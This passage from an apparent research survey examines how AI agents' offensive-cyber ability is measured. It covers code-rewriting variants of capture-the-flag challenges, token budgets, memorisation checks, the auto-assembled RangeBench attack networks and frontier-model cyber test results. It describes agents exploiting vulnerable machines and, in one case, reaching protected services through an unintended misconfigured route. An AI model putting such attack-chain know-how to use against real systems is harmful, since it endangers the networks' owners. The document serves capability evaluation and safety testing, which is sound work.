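| Renaming, then combined insertions | 55.7% | 45% |
| PyObfuscator | 28.4% | 12% |

The right-hand column is needed because three of the InterCode challenges can be solved without reading the program. The agent only has to run it to get the flag, which works just as well after obfuscation, and nearly every configuration solved every version. The estimates assume a perfect score on these three. Honarvar and colleagues argue that such challenges should no longer be used to evaluate language models, and the method also helps to find them.

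The number of tool calls gives a second measure of difficulty. In 1,040 attempts at each version, the agents made 4,440 calls on the originals (about 4.3 per attempt), 4,535 after renaming (about 4.4) and 8,776 after combined insertions (about 8.4). Most of the increase came from running more Python and from commands that search a file or print selected lines. In one transcript, DeepSeek V3.2 searched the padded code for functions typical of the encryption method, then read only the lines around them.

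These models all came out in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed nearly 100% of the time on even the longest tasks in its own narrow cyber suite.

### Equal behaviour, unequal difficulty

All 24 versions of a challenge behave identically, but they are clearly not isomorphs in the psychometric sense, because combined insertions made the challenges much harder. These insertions acted as a radical (a feature that changes difficulty) even though they don't affect the output. GSM-Symbolic had a similar problem when its templates preserved the reasoning but used larger numbers.

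Renaming looks like an incidental change. The solve rate fell by only 0.7 points, and the reported uncertainty implies a 95% confidence interval for the drop of roughly −2 to 3 points. The whole interval lies within a limit of 5 points, which is stronger evidence of a small effect than merely failing to find a difference. The number of tool calls also barely changed.

However, the originals were so easy that a moderate change in difficulty would barely have changed the solve rates. The same interval is consistent with renaming having added up to about 1.4 units of difficulty on the Rasch scale. An increase of 1.4 units would cut a solver's chance on a harder challenge from 50% to 20%.

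Other pairs in the tree suggest that renaming does add a little difficulty. It lowered the solve rate by 7.3 points on code with inserted loops (from 88.5% to 81.2%) and by 8.3 points on code with combined insertions. On the Rasch scale, renaming added about 0.3 units of difficulty to the originals, 0.6 to the versions with loops and 0.3 to those with combined insertions. These figures are rough because they pool models and challenges of different strengths. But they are consistent with a small, fairly steady effect that was hard to see on the originals because their solve rates were so high.

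Renaming may also matter more in padded code, because it removes the meaningful names that help a reader tell the original code from the padding. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, found a similar pattern when they asked models to fix bugs in rewritten Java code. Renaming alone rarely hurt performance, but it made structural changes more damaging.

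Honarvar and colleagues conclude that combined insertions do more harm than the sum of their parts, but this also depends on the choice of scale. It is true in percentage points, since the combined rewrite lowered the solve rate by 34 points and the four separate ones lowered it by at most 28 in total. It is not true on the Rasch scale, where the combined rewrite added 3.3 units of difficulty and the separate ones added at least 3.6 in total. The combined version contains less of each insertion, so mixing them may still make the code harder to read, but the solve rates alone don't establish this.

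These results suggest that designers of generators need to test behaviour-preserving changes just as they would test any other supposedly incidental feature. The tests should preferably use challenges that the test-takers solve about half the time, because a change that looks harmless on an easy challenge may not be on a hard one.

### Running out of tokens

The token limit ended 97.9% of the unsuccessful runs. Submitting three wrong flags ended 1.1%, and a limit of 50 messages on InterCode challenges ended the remaining 1%. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that rewriting makes models work harder rather than leading them to wrong answers. The solve rates therefore measure how often an agent finished within 200,000 tokens.

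A token limit can penalise long files even when they need no extra thought, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and many limits count this text each time. Suppose a file takes up 2,000 tokens before rewriting and 10,000 afterwards, and the agent reads it all and then takes 15 more steps. Resending the file in those steps uses 30,000 tokens in the first case and 150,000 in the second, which leaves fewer tokens for the agent's other work.

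There is good evidence that larger token budgets help agents on cyber tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They drew on results from 71 challenges in AISI's private suite, where agents could use up to 50 million tokens, 250 times the limit for Evolve-CTF. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget in that suite raised the solve rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

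Token budgets can also change comparisons between models. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes, and with 50 million, tasks that take an expert around four hours.

But hitting the limit does not prove that an agent needed more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes. One unnamed model reached a limit of 2.5 million tokens on 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, yet doubling the limit barely improved its score. The model often repeated plans that had already failed. On InterCode-CTF, the gains for both models tested slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens.

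The limit of 200,000 tokens was therefore probably generous for the original InterCode challenges, but it is less clear whether it was enough for the rewritten ones. In one failed run on an obfuscated Cybench challenge, the model recognised that the code was compressed but made an error in its unpacking script. By the time it wrote a correct one, it had too few tokens left to finish. It might well have succeeded with a higher limit, though we can't tell from one transcript how common such cases were.

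Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that some failed runs might succeed with more tokens, but argue that the rewritten challenges would still take much more effort. This is right, but a challenge that takes a model twice as long is very different from one it cannot solve. A tester could tell these cases apart by plotting the solve rate against the token budget for each version. If the curve for combined insertions eventually met the curve for the originals, the rewriting would only have slowed the agents down. If it levelled off lower, some agents would have been unable to solve the rewritten challenges at any budget tested.

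*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends producing such curves by running the agent once with a large budget and then working out what it would have achieved with smaller ones, which avoids a separate set of runs at every budget. Measured this way, Cybench scores also rise with the budget. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, adds that readers can learn little about a model from its Cybench score unless the budget is stated too.

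Cost is the main obstacle to repeating the Evolve-CTF runs. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so repeating all 24,960 Evolve-CTF runs at that price would cost about $250,000. Repeating only the originals and the combined insertions would take 2,080 runs and cost about $21,000. The cost could be lower because many of these challenges are easy.

The 200,000-token limit may also have affected the comparison of reasoning settings. Honarvar and colleagues scored each configuration by how often it beat another one on the same version. High reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4% and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 56.1%, and they conclude that explicit reasoning has little effect. But if reasoning text counted towards the limit, the models that reasoned more had fewer tokens left for reading files and running code. More reasoning might help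 if the limit were higher.

### Is reading awkward code part of hacking?

Whether the lower scores on rewritten versions are valid depends on the skill the tester wants to measure. Malware analysts often have to read disguised code, and attackers search large programs in which only a few lines matter. Searching padded code efficiently is therefore a useful skill, and a tester interested in reverse engineering might reasonably count it.

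Dynastic, by contrast, is a cryptography test in which the agent has to understand a cipher and reverse it. If the agent fails because the cipher is hidden among loops that never run, its lower score would be misleading evidence that it is weak at cryptography.

The padding is also unlike most real code. De Koning and colleagues used only rewrites that people had rated as natural, because earlier work found that unnatural ones caused many of the changes in models' answers. PyObfuscator is a particularly narrow test because much of the difficulty lies in unpacking one tool's output, which a model could learn to recognise in training.

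Testers should therefore report results for each version separately. PyObfuscator is involved in 12 of the 24 versions, so it has a large influence on any average across the whole family, including the one Honarvar and colleagues use to rank models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, and it did visibly better than the others on several obfuscated versions and on the combined insertions. Its lead is partly due to coping better with altered code, which testers might not want to count as skill at finding weaknesses.

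However, nearly every configuration solved the original challenges, so they could not be used to rank the models. Scores varied more on the combined insertions. Rewriting can make a saturated challenge informative again, if the added difficulty is a kind the tester cares about.

### What rewriting reveals about contamination

Researchers often use rewritten code to look for memorisation. *SrDetection* (2026), a method for finding leaked material in code models, treats a systematic change in a model's behaviour between a piece of code and its rewritten versions as a likely sign of memorisation. The agents' extra searching and the token limit are a simpler explanation for Evolve-CTF's 34-point drop after combined insertions than memorisation, the cause this reasoning would suggest.

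A small drop is equally hard to interpret. Agents still solved 97.3% of the challenges after renaming, which is good evidence that they did not depend on familiar names. But a model could have remembered the solution, because renaming a cipher's variables does not change how to reverse it.

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a task still helps a model after the task is renamed. They used tasks in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system should behave. They trained two copies of a model on different halves of the tasks, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, training on a task raised the solve rate by 7.6 points on the original version and 4.2 points on the renamed version, more than half the original gain.

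Renaming also lowered the same model's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had not trained on, so memorisation could not have caused that drop. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, dropped 1.3 points on such tasks, which could be due to chance. A model can therefore lose points without having memorised anything, or still benefit from memorisation after the names change.

Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2% after renaming, mostly because the grader required exact names that were missing from many task descriptions. On the 90 tasks that Bisharat and colleagues could grade by behaviour instead, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1. Hacking challenges don't have this problem because the grader checks only the flag.

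The obfuscated versions of Evolve-CTF provide better evidence about whether agents had memorised the flags. None of the rewrites changes the flag or the task description, so an agent that had memorised the flag could have submitted it without unpacking the code. Yet agents solved only about 12% of the obfuscated challenges that required any reading, so they were probably not submitting memorised flags on most of the originals. Memorised solutions are harder to rule out, because a model may recall a solution only after recognising the code.

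The choice of challenges further limits the evidence. Honarvar and colleagues selected challenges that models could already solve, because performance can't drop on a challenge that no model solves. Only two of Cybench's 18 Python challenges qualified, Dynastic and Primary Knowledge, and models received the easier of the benchmark's two prompts for both. The rest came from InterCode-CTF, and models had probably seen parts of it in training.

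Memory can do little to raise scores on challenges this easy, as with strong models on GSM-Symbolic. It would matter most on harder Cybench challenges that a model cannot solve without it, and those are poorly represented here. The selected challenges may also include some that models solved only because they remembered them, but the near-perfect scores after renaming suggest that any such memory did not depend on the names.

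The 98.0% baseline is sound because Honarvar and colleagues reran the original challenges under the same conditions as the rewritten versions. It therefore already includes chance failures, unlike the 100% baseline that Benkraouda and colleagues used.

Comparing old and new material can strengthen the case for memorisation. De Koning and colleagues rewrote bugs from Defects4J, an old and widely used collection, and from GitBug-Java, a newer one. Average success on Defects4J fell by between 4.1% for GPT-4o and 15.98% for Llama 3.1, and the effects on GitBug-Java were smaller. The drops were also larger where the original code was more predictable to the model, a common sign that the code was in its training data. This is stronger evidence than a drop alone, but predictable code may just be conventional code, which loses more of its familiar look when rewritten. The newer bugs date from 2023,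 so they may also have been in some of the models' training data.

A more direct check is to contaminate a model on purpose. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) used this approach to test 20 ways of updating a benchmark. It took models that showed no signs of having seen the original questions and trained them on those questions. A good update should leave a clean model's results unchanged and remove the contaminated model's advantage, but none of the 20 methods did both well.

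No one has tested Evolve-CTF this way. Its developers could train one copy of a model on the solutions to half the challenges and another copy on the rest, then run both on every version. The advantage kept by the copy that had seen the solution would show how much each rewrite reduces the benefit of memorization. Sixteen challenges would probably be too few for a precise answer, and the originals would need to be harder, so that a copy that hadn't seen the solutions would sometimes fail.

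## RangeBench: assembled networks with matched variants

Evolve-CTF rewrites one program at a time, but an attack on a company usually passes through several machines. The attacker breaks into one that is reachable from the internet, then uses it to reach others closed to outsiders. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI agents can carry out such attacks safely.

Experts usually build ranges by hand, which takes a long time. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that two attack routes for a three-day defence exercise took up to 30 person-months of expert work. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI hacking agents, notes that networks with several machines are also relatively costly to maintain. In May 2026, UK AISI had only two ranges and left them out of its estimates of how long a task models can complete, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous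 AI cyber capability advancing?*

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that automatically assembles ranges from existing vulnerable programs. The team used it to build RangeBench, a test with 1,148 ranges. Each attack path appears in four networks of different sizes, so a tester can see how much network size affects difficulty.

### Assembling a network from tested parts

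RangeFactory takes its parts from two existing collections of programs with known vulnerabilities. An AI agent first attacks each program separately. If the attack works, the system records what access the attack needed and what it gained, such as the ability to read files or run commands. This step succeeded for 239 of 257 programs.

The records show which attacks can follow one another. For example, an attack that only lets the intruder read files can't enable one that requires running commands. Earlier generators usually needed experts to supply this information. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) released 100,000 sample networks, but its generator uses hand-written rules about what an attacker needs to exploit each weakness and what they gain from it.

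RangeFactory then fills templates of company networks with compatible parts. All five templates have three layers with one vulnerable machine in each, and an attacker can reach a deeper layer only from the one before it. The system checked 23,789 combinations and rejected 92% as incompatible, leaving 1,840 candidate networks.

Finally, the system built each candidate network and had an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attack it using instructions saved from the earlier attacks. The agent completed the whole path in 1,148 networks (62%), and RangeBench includes only these. They contain 287 different chains of three vulnerabilities, each in four network sizes.

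Running the full attack is an important check. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 started up correctly, but the agent completed only 120, including 31 that needed a retry with advice on what had gone wrong. The remaining 70 that started had no proven route through them. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) used a less demanding check on 226 generated exercises, confirming that the machines, files and connections were in place but leaving the attacks on vulnerable machines to the participants. RangeFactory's results suggest that an exercise could pass such a check and still be impossible to finish.

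Building a candidate and attacking it for the first time took 16 minutes on average, which comes to about 26 minutes of computer time per range kept. These figures exclude the attacks on single programs and the hours spent designing the system, which Jiang and colleagues did not record.

### How network size affects success

The four versions of a chain have about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The vulnerable machines stay the same, and the added ones play no part in the intended attack. Each chain is therefore an item family, and network size is a possible radical.

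Jiang and colleagues ran four models once on every range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. For the size comparison, they gave each agent a map of the network, the vulnerability on each target and any credentials it needed.

| Model | 7 machines | 12 machines | 31 machines | 50 machines | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 10.6 | 0.43 |
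| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 10.1 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 10.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 9.8 | 0.54 |

The log-odds of a success rate P are ln(P / (1 − P)). For Kimi-K3, they fall from ln(0.608 / 0.392) = 0.44 to ln(0.502 / 0.498) = 0.01. In an additive difficulty model such as the LLTM, a radical that makes a task harder should lower every AI model's log-odds by the same amount. The four drops are similar enough to fit this pattern. If the pattern holds, a tester could measure the effect of network size on a few models, then use that measurement to compare other models that faced networks of different sizes.

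However, the drops are just as similar in percentage points, so they don't support the additive model over a simpler rule that every model loses ten points. With a common shift of 0.46 in log-odds, Kimi-K3 would lose about 11 points and GPT-5.6-Luna about 8.5. One run on each of 287 chains is far too little data to distinguish these drops from the reported 10.6 and 9.8.

Varying the information that agents receive gives a better test. Jiang and colleagues also ran every range giving agents only the entry address and the goal, and again giving them the network map as well.

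| Model | Address and goal | With network map | With vulnerabilities and credentials too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

Between the first column and the last, Kimi-K3 gained 40 percentage points and GPT-5.6-Luna gained 19. In log-odds, all four models gained similar amounts, between 1.76 and 1.93, as an additive model predicts. A fixed gain in percentage points would not fit these results. The map alone added only 2 to 5 points, so most of the improvement came from the final step.

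### Averages over chains

Both comparisons average over all the chains, which can understate the effect of network size on individual chains. Suppose half the chains are two units easier than a model's ability and the other half are two units harder. The model's average success rate is then 50%. If a larger network makes every chain one unit harder, the average falls to 39%, a drop of only 0.45 in log-odds. The effect of network size on a typical chain could therefore be about twice as large as the table suggests.

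The same averages could also occur if a tenth of the chains became unsolvable in large networks and the rest were unaffected. A tester would need results for each chain, preferably from several runs, to tell these cases apart or to fit a family model.

Even the average drop is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues use a very cautious method that treats the 287 chains as the independent units. Their interval for the change in Kimi-K3's success rate runs from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4, and the intervals for the other three models also include zero. A standard calculation that assumes runs on the small and large versions of a chain are unrelated gives narrower intervals. Its 95% interval for Kimi-K3 is a drop of about 3 to 19 points, and the other models' intervals also exclude zero. A real decline therefore seems likely.

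The published rates have two unexplained features, though. With one run per range, each rate in the size table should be a whole number of successes out of 287, but 10 of the 16 rates are not. For example, the table gives Kimi-K3 a rate of 60.8% in the smallest networks, but 174 successes would be 60.6% and 175 would be 61.0%. The rates also fall very evenly. All 12 drops from one size to the next are between 3.2 and 3.7 points, whereas chance would normally shift each drop by a point or more.

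The table may contain smoothed or adjusted figures, but Jiang and colleagues don't mention any adjustment. Until someone repeats the runs, the close agreement between models is weaker evidence for an additive effect than it first appears.

### More machines, more time

Agents also did more work in larger networks. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of tool calls rose by 51 to 74% and the median time by 71 to 84%. In the largest networks, the median run took 60.0 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 minutes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These times include some delays that don't count towards the one-hour limit, so they can exceed it. Many of these runs probably used most or all of their allowed time.

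A longer limit might therefore shrink the drop for these two models, as a larger token budget might have done in Evolve-CTF. It would probably help GPT-5.6-Luna less, because its median run in the largest networks lasted only 35 minutes. Its success rate still fell by almost as much. Similar drops may have different causes, so a correction measured with one time limit might not work with another.

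### Success at each step

Each vulnerable machine holds a hidden objective, so the test also records how far an agent got. With full information, Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna reached the first in 44.3% and the third in 23.5%. Across the four models, 24.5 to 47.0% of the runs that reached the first objective did not reach the third. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap".

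Despite the name, the step-by-step rates don't show agents struggling more as an attack goes on. Kimi-K3 took the first machine 74% of the time. After that, it had an 87% chance of taking the second, and from there an 87% chance of taking the third. If every step had succeeded independently at the first machine's rate, Kimi-K3 would have completed only 40% of the paths. The gap exists mainly because one failure at any point ends the attack.

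The runs that got past the first machine are also a selected group. They may have involved easier networks, or an agent that had made a good start. Starting every agent from the same foothold inside each network would remove this selection. Jiang and colleagues did not do this, but they note that such runs are needed to tell whether agents fail later because the vulnerabilities are harder or because the agents lose track of a long attack.

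### One run per condition

A single run is also weak evidence of how reliably an agent can solve a particular range. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent three times on eight hand-built ranges. GPT-5.5 reached 31.7% of the objectives on average, but 43.9% in at least one of its three attempts. In one range, it failed to break into a service with a standard tool, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own. If RangeBench runs vary as much, a model that solves a chain in a small network and fails it in a large one may have done so by chance, not because of the network's size.

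Jiang and colleagues could have measured this variation from a separate collection of attack records, for which they ran Kimi-K3 twice on each range with full information. But they report only the combined success rate, not how often the two runs agreed.

### Which networks survive the check

RangeFactory discards every candidate network that its checking agent can't complete, so the choice of agent affects which networks end up in the test. Some of the 692 discarded networks were probably impossible, but others may have been too hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro even with instructions. Jiang and colleagues had Kimi-K3 try 150 of them with the same instructions and limits, and it completed 12 (8%). At that rate, Kimi-K3 could complete about 55 of the 692. A stronger agent might be able to complete some of the rest.

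This selection probably removes the hardest networks, which would be the most useful for testing the strongest models. It may also hide some of the effect of size. Judging by the counts, each chain passed in all four sizes or in none, so RangeBench contains no chain that the checking agent could solve in a small network but not in a larger one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the four models tested, which might have given it an advantage. Jiang and colleagues argue that it had no simple advantage, since it finished behind Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2. This is weak evidence, because a model can gain several points from favourable selection and still come third. A second set of ranges, checked by a different model, would show how much the scores depend on which model does the checking.

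Few broken networks pass the check. In an audit of 150 accepted ranges, 146 preserved the original behaviour of their vulnerabilities. But an accepted range may also have an easier, unintended route, as in CyberSecEval 2.

### Old vulnerabilities in new networks

No model could have memorised a RangeBench network before its release, but every vulnerability in the network may have appeared in a model's training data. The vulnerabilities were publicly disclosed between 2010 and 2026, and the training data probably included instructions for exploiting many of them. A RangeBench network is like the shift cipher with a new key, except that the solver must also find the right machines and carry out several known attacks in order.

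This complicates the comparison of information levels. Agents' success rates more than double when they are told which vulnerability each target has. They no longer have to identify the weakness, and its name may also help them recall a published attack. Jiang and colleagues accept that both could contribute to the increase.

RangeBench's 287 chains contain 861 vulnerable machines but use only 213 of the tested programs, so each program appears in about four chains, or 16 ranges. A model that remembers an attack on one program could benefit in all 16. The chains also share five network layouts, so the 1,148 ranges are a much narrower sample than 1,148 independently designed ranges would be.

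Testers could look for this effect by comparing vulnerabilities disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff, as the study of programming problems did. The range of disclosure dates should make this possible for some models, although newer vulnerabilities may differ from older ones in other ways.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem in a separate test of web applications, where 18 of the 110 vulnerabilities were previously undisclosed and the researchers planted 36 themselves.

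### Other ranges of 2026

Six senior security experts built AgentCyberRange, which has 156 machines across eight network ranges. It gives agents three levels of information, and some ranges include honeypots (decoys meant to catch intruders) or a simulated defender. The ranges are more varied than RangeBench's three-step chains, but eight are too few to estimate the effect of any one feature. No range appears in several sizes, so a difference in results between two ranges could have many causes.

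RangeBench ranks GLM-5.2 above DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the only available comparison with another ranking supports that order. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 also got further than DeepSeek V4-Pro on The Last Ones, a hand-built range with 32 steps and about 20 machines. The agreement is encouraging, but two rankings of the same two models would match by chance half the time.

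In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) made a different matched comparison by running the same networks with and without an AI defender. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, an AI attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. This effect is much larger than that of adding machines in RangeBench, but it is harder to calibrate because the difficulty depends on the defender's model and on what it does in each run. To compare scores, two laboratories would need to use the same defender and probably many runs.

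Ranges built carefully by hand can still have faults. The builders of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, spent five months on it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*) and deliberately planted no route through it. Yet a misconfigured router let the tested models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

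AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Jiang and colleagues tested neither model, but RangeBench would probably be easy for both, since a guided DeepSeek-V4-Pro could finish each path within an hour. RangeFactory would probably need longer chains, and a stronger agent to check them, to make networks that challenge either model.

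## What a score on generated challenges says about real hacking ability

Governments and AI companies test models on puzzles and simulated networks because they want to know what the models could do to real ones. Suppose a model solves 80% of the challenges from a generator, and a tester concludes that it could break into a company's network. Even if the 80% is accurate, the conclusion depends on four further assumptions:

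1. The templates are a fair sample of the skills that a break-in requires.
2. The scaffold lets the model show what it can do.
3. The difficulty scale means something outside the test.
4. Models that do better on the test also do better against real targets.

Psychometricians call the reasoning that links a test score to a real ability a validity argument. Most evidence on the assumptions behind this argument comes from challenges that people wrote by hand, because researchers have rarely compared generated challenges with anything else.

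### Knowing about hacking and doing it

A test about hacking can measure a skill other than hacking. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues built CAIBench with both multiple-choice questions about security and practical challenges. Models scored much higher on the questions, and the researchers concluded that knowing about security does not imply an ability to attack or defend.

A higher score on one test than on another doesn't by itself establish a gap in skill. Models can guess on multiple-choice questions, and two tests of the same skill can give different scores because one is easier. Differences between models are better evidence. CyberMetric and SecEval are two of the question sets. The company that built CAIBench also owns the alias models.

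| Model | CyberMetric questions | SecEval questions | Cybench challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

The four models score within two points of each other on CyberMetric, yet the best solved three times as many Cybench challenges as the worst. alias0 had the highest SecEval score but solved half as many Cybench challenges as GPT-5. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and newer models have far surpassed these Cybench scores. But a tester with only the quiz results could not have told which of these models was better at hacking.

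Practical tests can also give conflicting results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 on Cybench by 46% to 28%, while GPT-5 did better on simulated networks, by 60% to 50%, though the second difference is apparently one network out of ten. alias1 showed a larger contrast, solving 67% of a set of basic challenges but only 6 of 27 challenges involving robots. Those six were mostly the simpler ones, such as robots that still had their default passwords. A generator that produced only basic challenges would not have revealed this weakness.

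### What the tools contribute

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, released in April 2026, tested ten models on all 200 NYU challenges. It used an extended version of D-CIPHER and compared two operating systems, ordinary Ubuntu and a version of Kali Linux with more than 100 hacking tools preinstalled. Kali raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 59% of the challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 52%. The operating system therefore made more difference than the 7-point gap between the top two models, and two laboratories with different set-ups could easily have ranked them in the opposite order.

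Automatically written prompts and tips for each type of challenge often lowered agents' scores when the agents already had good tools. Using a stronger model to plan and a weaker one to carry out the plan brought no real benefit. Testers therefore can't assume that the most elaborate scaffold gives the best estimate of a model's ability.

It is also hard to say which scaffold is better in general. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the NYU challenges and EnIGMA solved 13.5%, and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER dividing the work among three agents. But EnIGMA beat D-CIPHER with all three models in CTFusion's runs on the old NYU challenges.

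The consultancy Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model without its scaffold materially understates the risk. Its index rates 18 American and Chinese models on how well they find vulnerabilities and how far they get in a complete attack. According to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the index, Claude Mythos led with 80 points and Claude Sonnet scored only 13, but Sonnet with a scaffold built for attacks performed about as well as Mythos. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding is consistent with the large gains from tools in Project Naptime.

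Low scores are therefore harder to interpret than high ones, which is a particular problem for a tester who wants to show that a model is safe to release.

### Human time as a difficulty scale

A solve rate of 80% on "hard" challenges means little to someone who doesn't know how hard they are. Cybench and AISI express difficulty as the time people need to solve a challenge, but measuring that time requires skilled people to attempt every challenge. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried in *BRIDGE* to estimate it from AI models' results instead.

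They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the results of many AI systems on several benchmarks, which gave each task a difficulty b. For 170 of the tasks, mostly in software and AI research, the research organisation METR had published the time h that a person with relevant knowledge would take. They then fitted a straight line:

log h = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in log h, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. If models' results place a new task two units above one that takes people 30 minutes, we can estimate, without having anyone attempt it, that the new task would take people 30 × 2.26² minutes, or about two and a half hours.

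BRIDGE covers hacking through Cybench. Liu and colleagues compared their time estimates with Cybench's first solve times, and 92.3% were between half and double the actual time. However, the correlation was weaker than on METR's tasks, with an R² of 0.45. With so many estimates that close, the low R² probably means either that most of the tasks took people similar times or that a few estimates were very far off. If the times were similar, guessing the same time for every task would also have worked fairly well.

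The comparison also leaves out every Cybench task that no model solved, and these hardest tasks matter most for judging the strongest models. The figure of 92.3% could mean 12 of 13 tasks, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. The Cybench results come from only nine models, eight of them from OpenAI, so the difficulties partly reflect what is hard for that company's models.

The two human measures also differ, since METR's times are for one knowledgeable person and Cybench's first solve times are for the fastest team in a competition. One would therefore expect estimates based on METR's times to be too long for Cybench, and it isn't clear why they weren't.

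*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks with tasks that take human experts from half a second to 25 hours. It reported that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every five months.

BRIDGE's validation did not include template-generated hacking challenges. In principle, the method would suit them well, because running models on new instances costs far less than having people attempt them. But BRIDGE estimates human time from a task's difficulty for models, and training can change that difficulty without changing how hard the task is for people. If practice on a generator made a template two units easier for the models, BRIDGE would cut its estimate of the human time to about a fifth, even though a person who had never seen the template would take as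 long as before.

### What testers used in late 2026

Public cyber tests now become obsolete within months. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests "totally saturated". US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models. If they use generated challenges, outsiders may never learn how well the challenges work.

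Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) retires CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, because it is saturated. It reports four other tests, all based on real software. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use known flaws. In Firefox 147, the model gets a set of crashes in an old version of the browser and must turn one into a working attack. OSS-Fuzz is harder because the model gets fully patched open-source software and no clues about where a flaw might be.

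| Result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least caused a memory-related crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top score, for taking control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working attack | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models are equally good at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz but differ greatly in how often they can exploit them, so a test that measured only finding flaws would have ranked them as equals. Top scores on OSS-Fuzz are still rare across its roughly 830 starting points. Scores on Firefox 147 are already close to the maximum, so that test will probably need replacing soon.

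None of these four tests makes its challenges from templates, but ExploitGym and ExploitBench both use random generation to stop models from reusing an answer. ExploitGym creates fresh flags. ExploitBench keeps the underlying flaw the same but reruns each attack with several randomised memory layouts, so an attack that relies on one fixed address fails.

AISI now has 96 short, narrow tasks, as well as longer ranges. It used 70 of the tasks in its July comparison of open and closed models so that it could include results from older models. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, meaning they typically need ten or more years of experience, so the set can do little to distinguish the strongest models from one another. The ranges lack active defenders and do not penalise an agent for setting off alerts.

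Security companies have moved towards realistic targets too. Irregular argues that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way its steps depend on each other, so its *CyScenarioBench* tests complete attack scenarios. Scores on this test could still rise in June 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs. Irregular's FrontierCyber goes further by using real systems with their normal defences and no planted vulnerabilities.

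### Agreement with other measures

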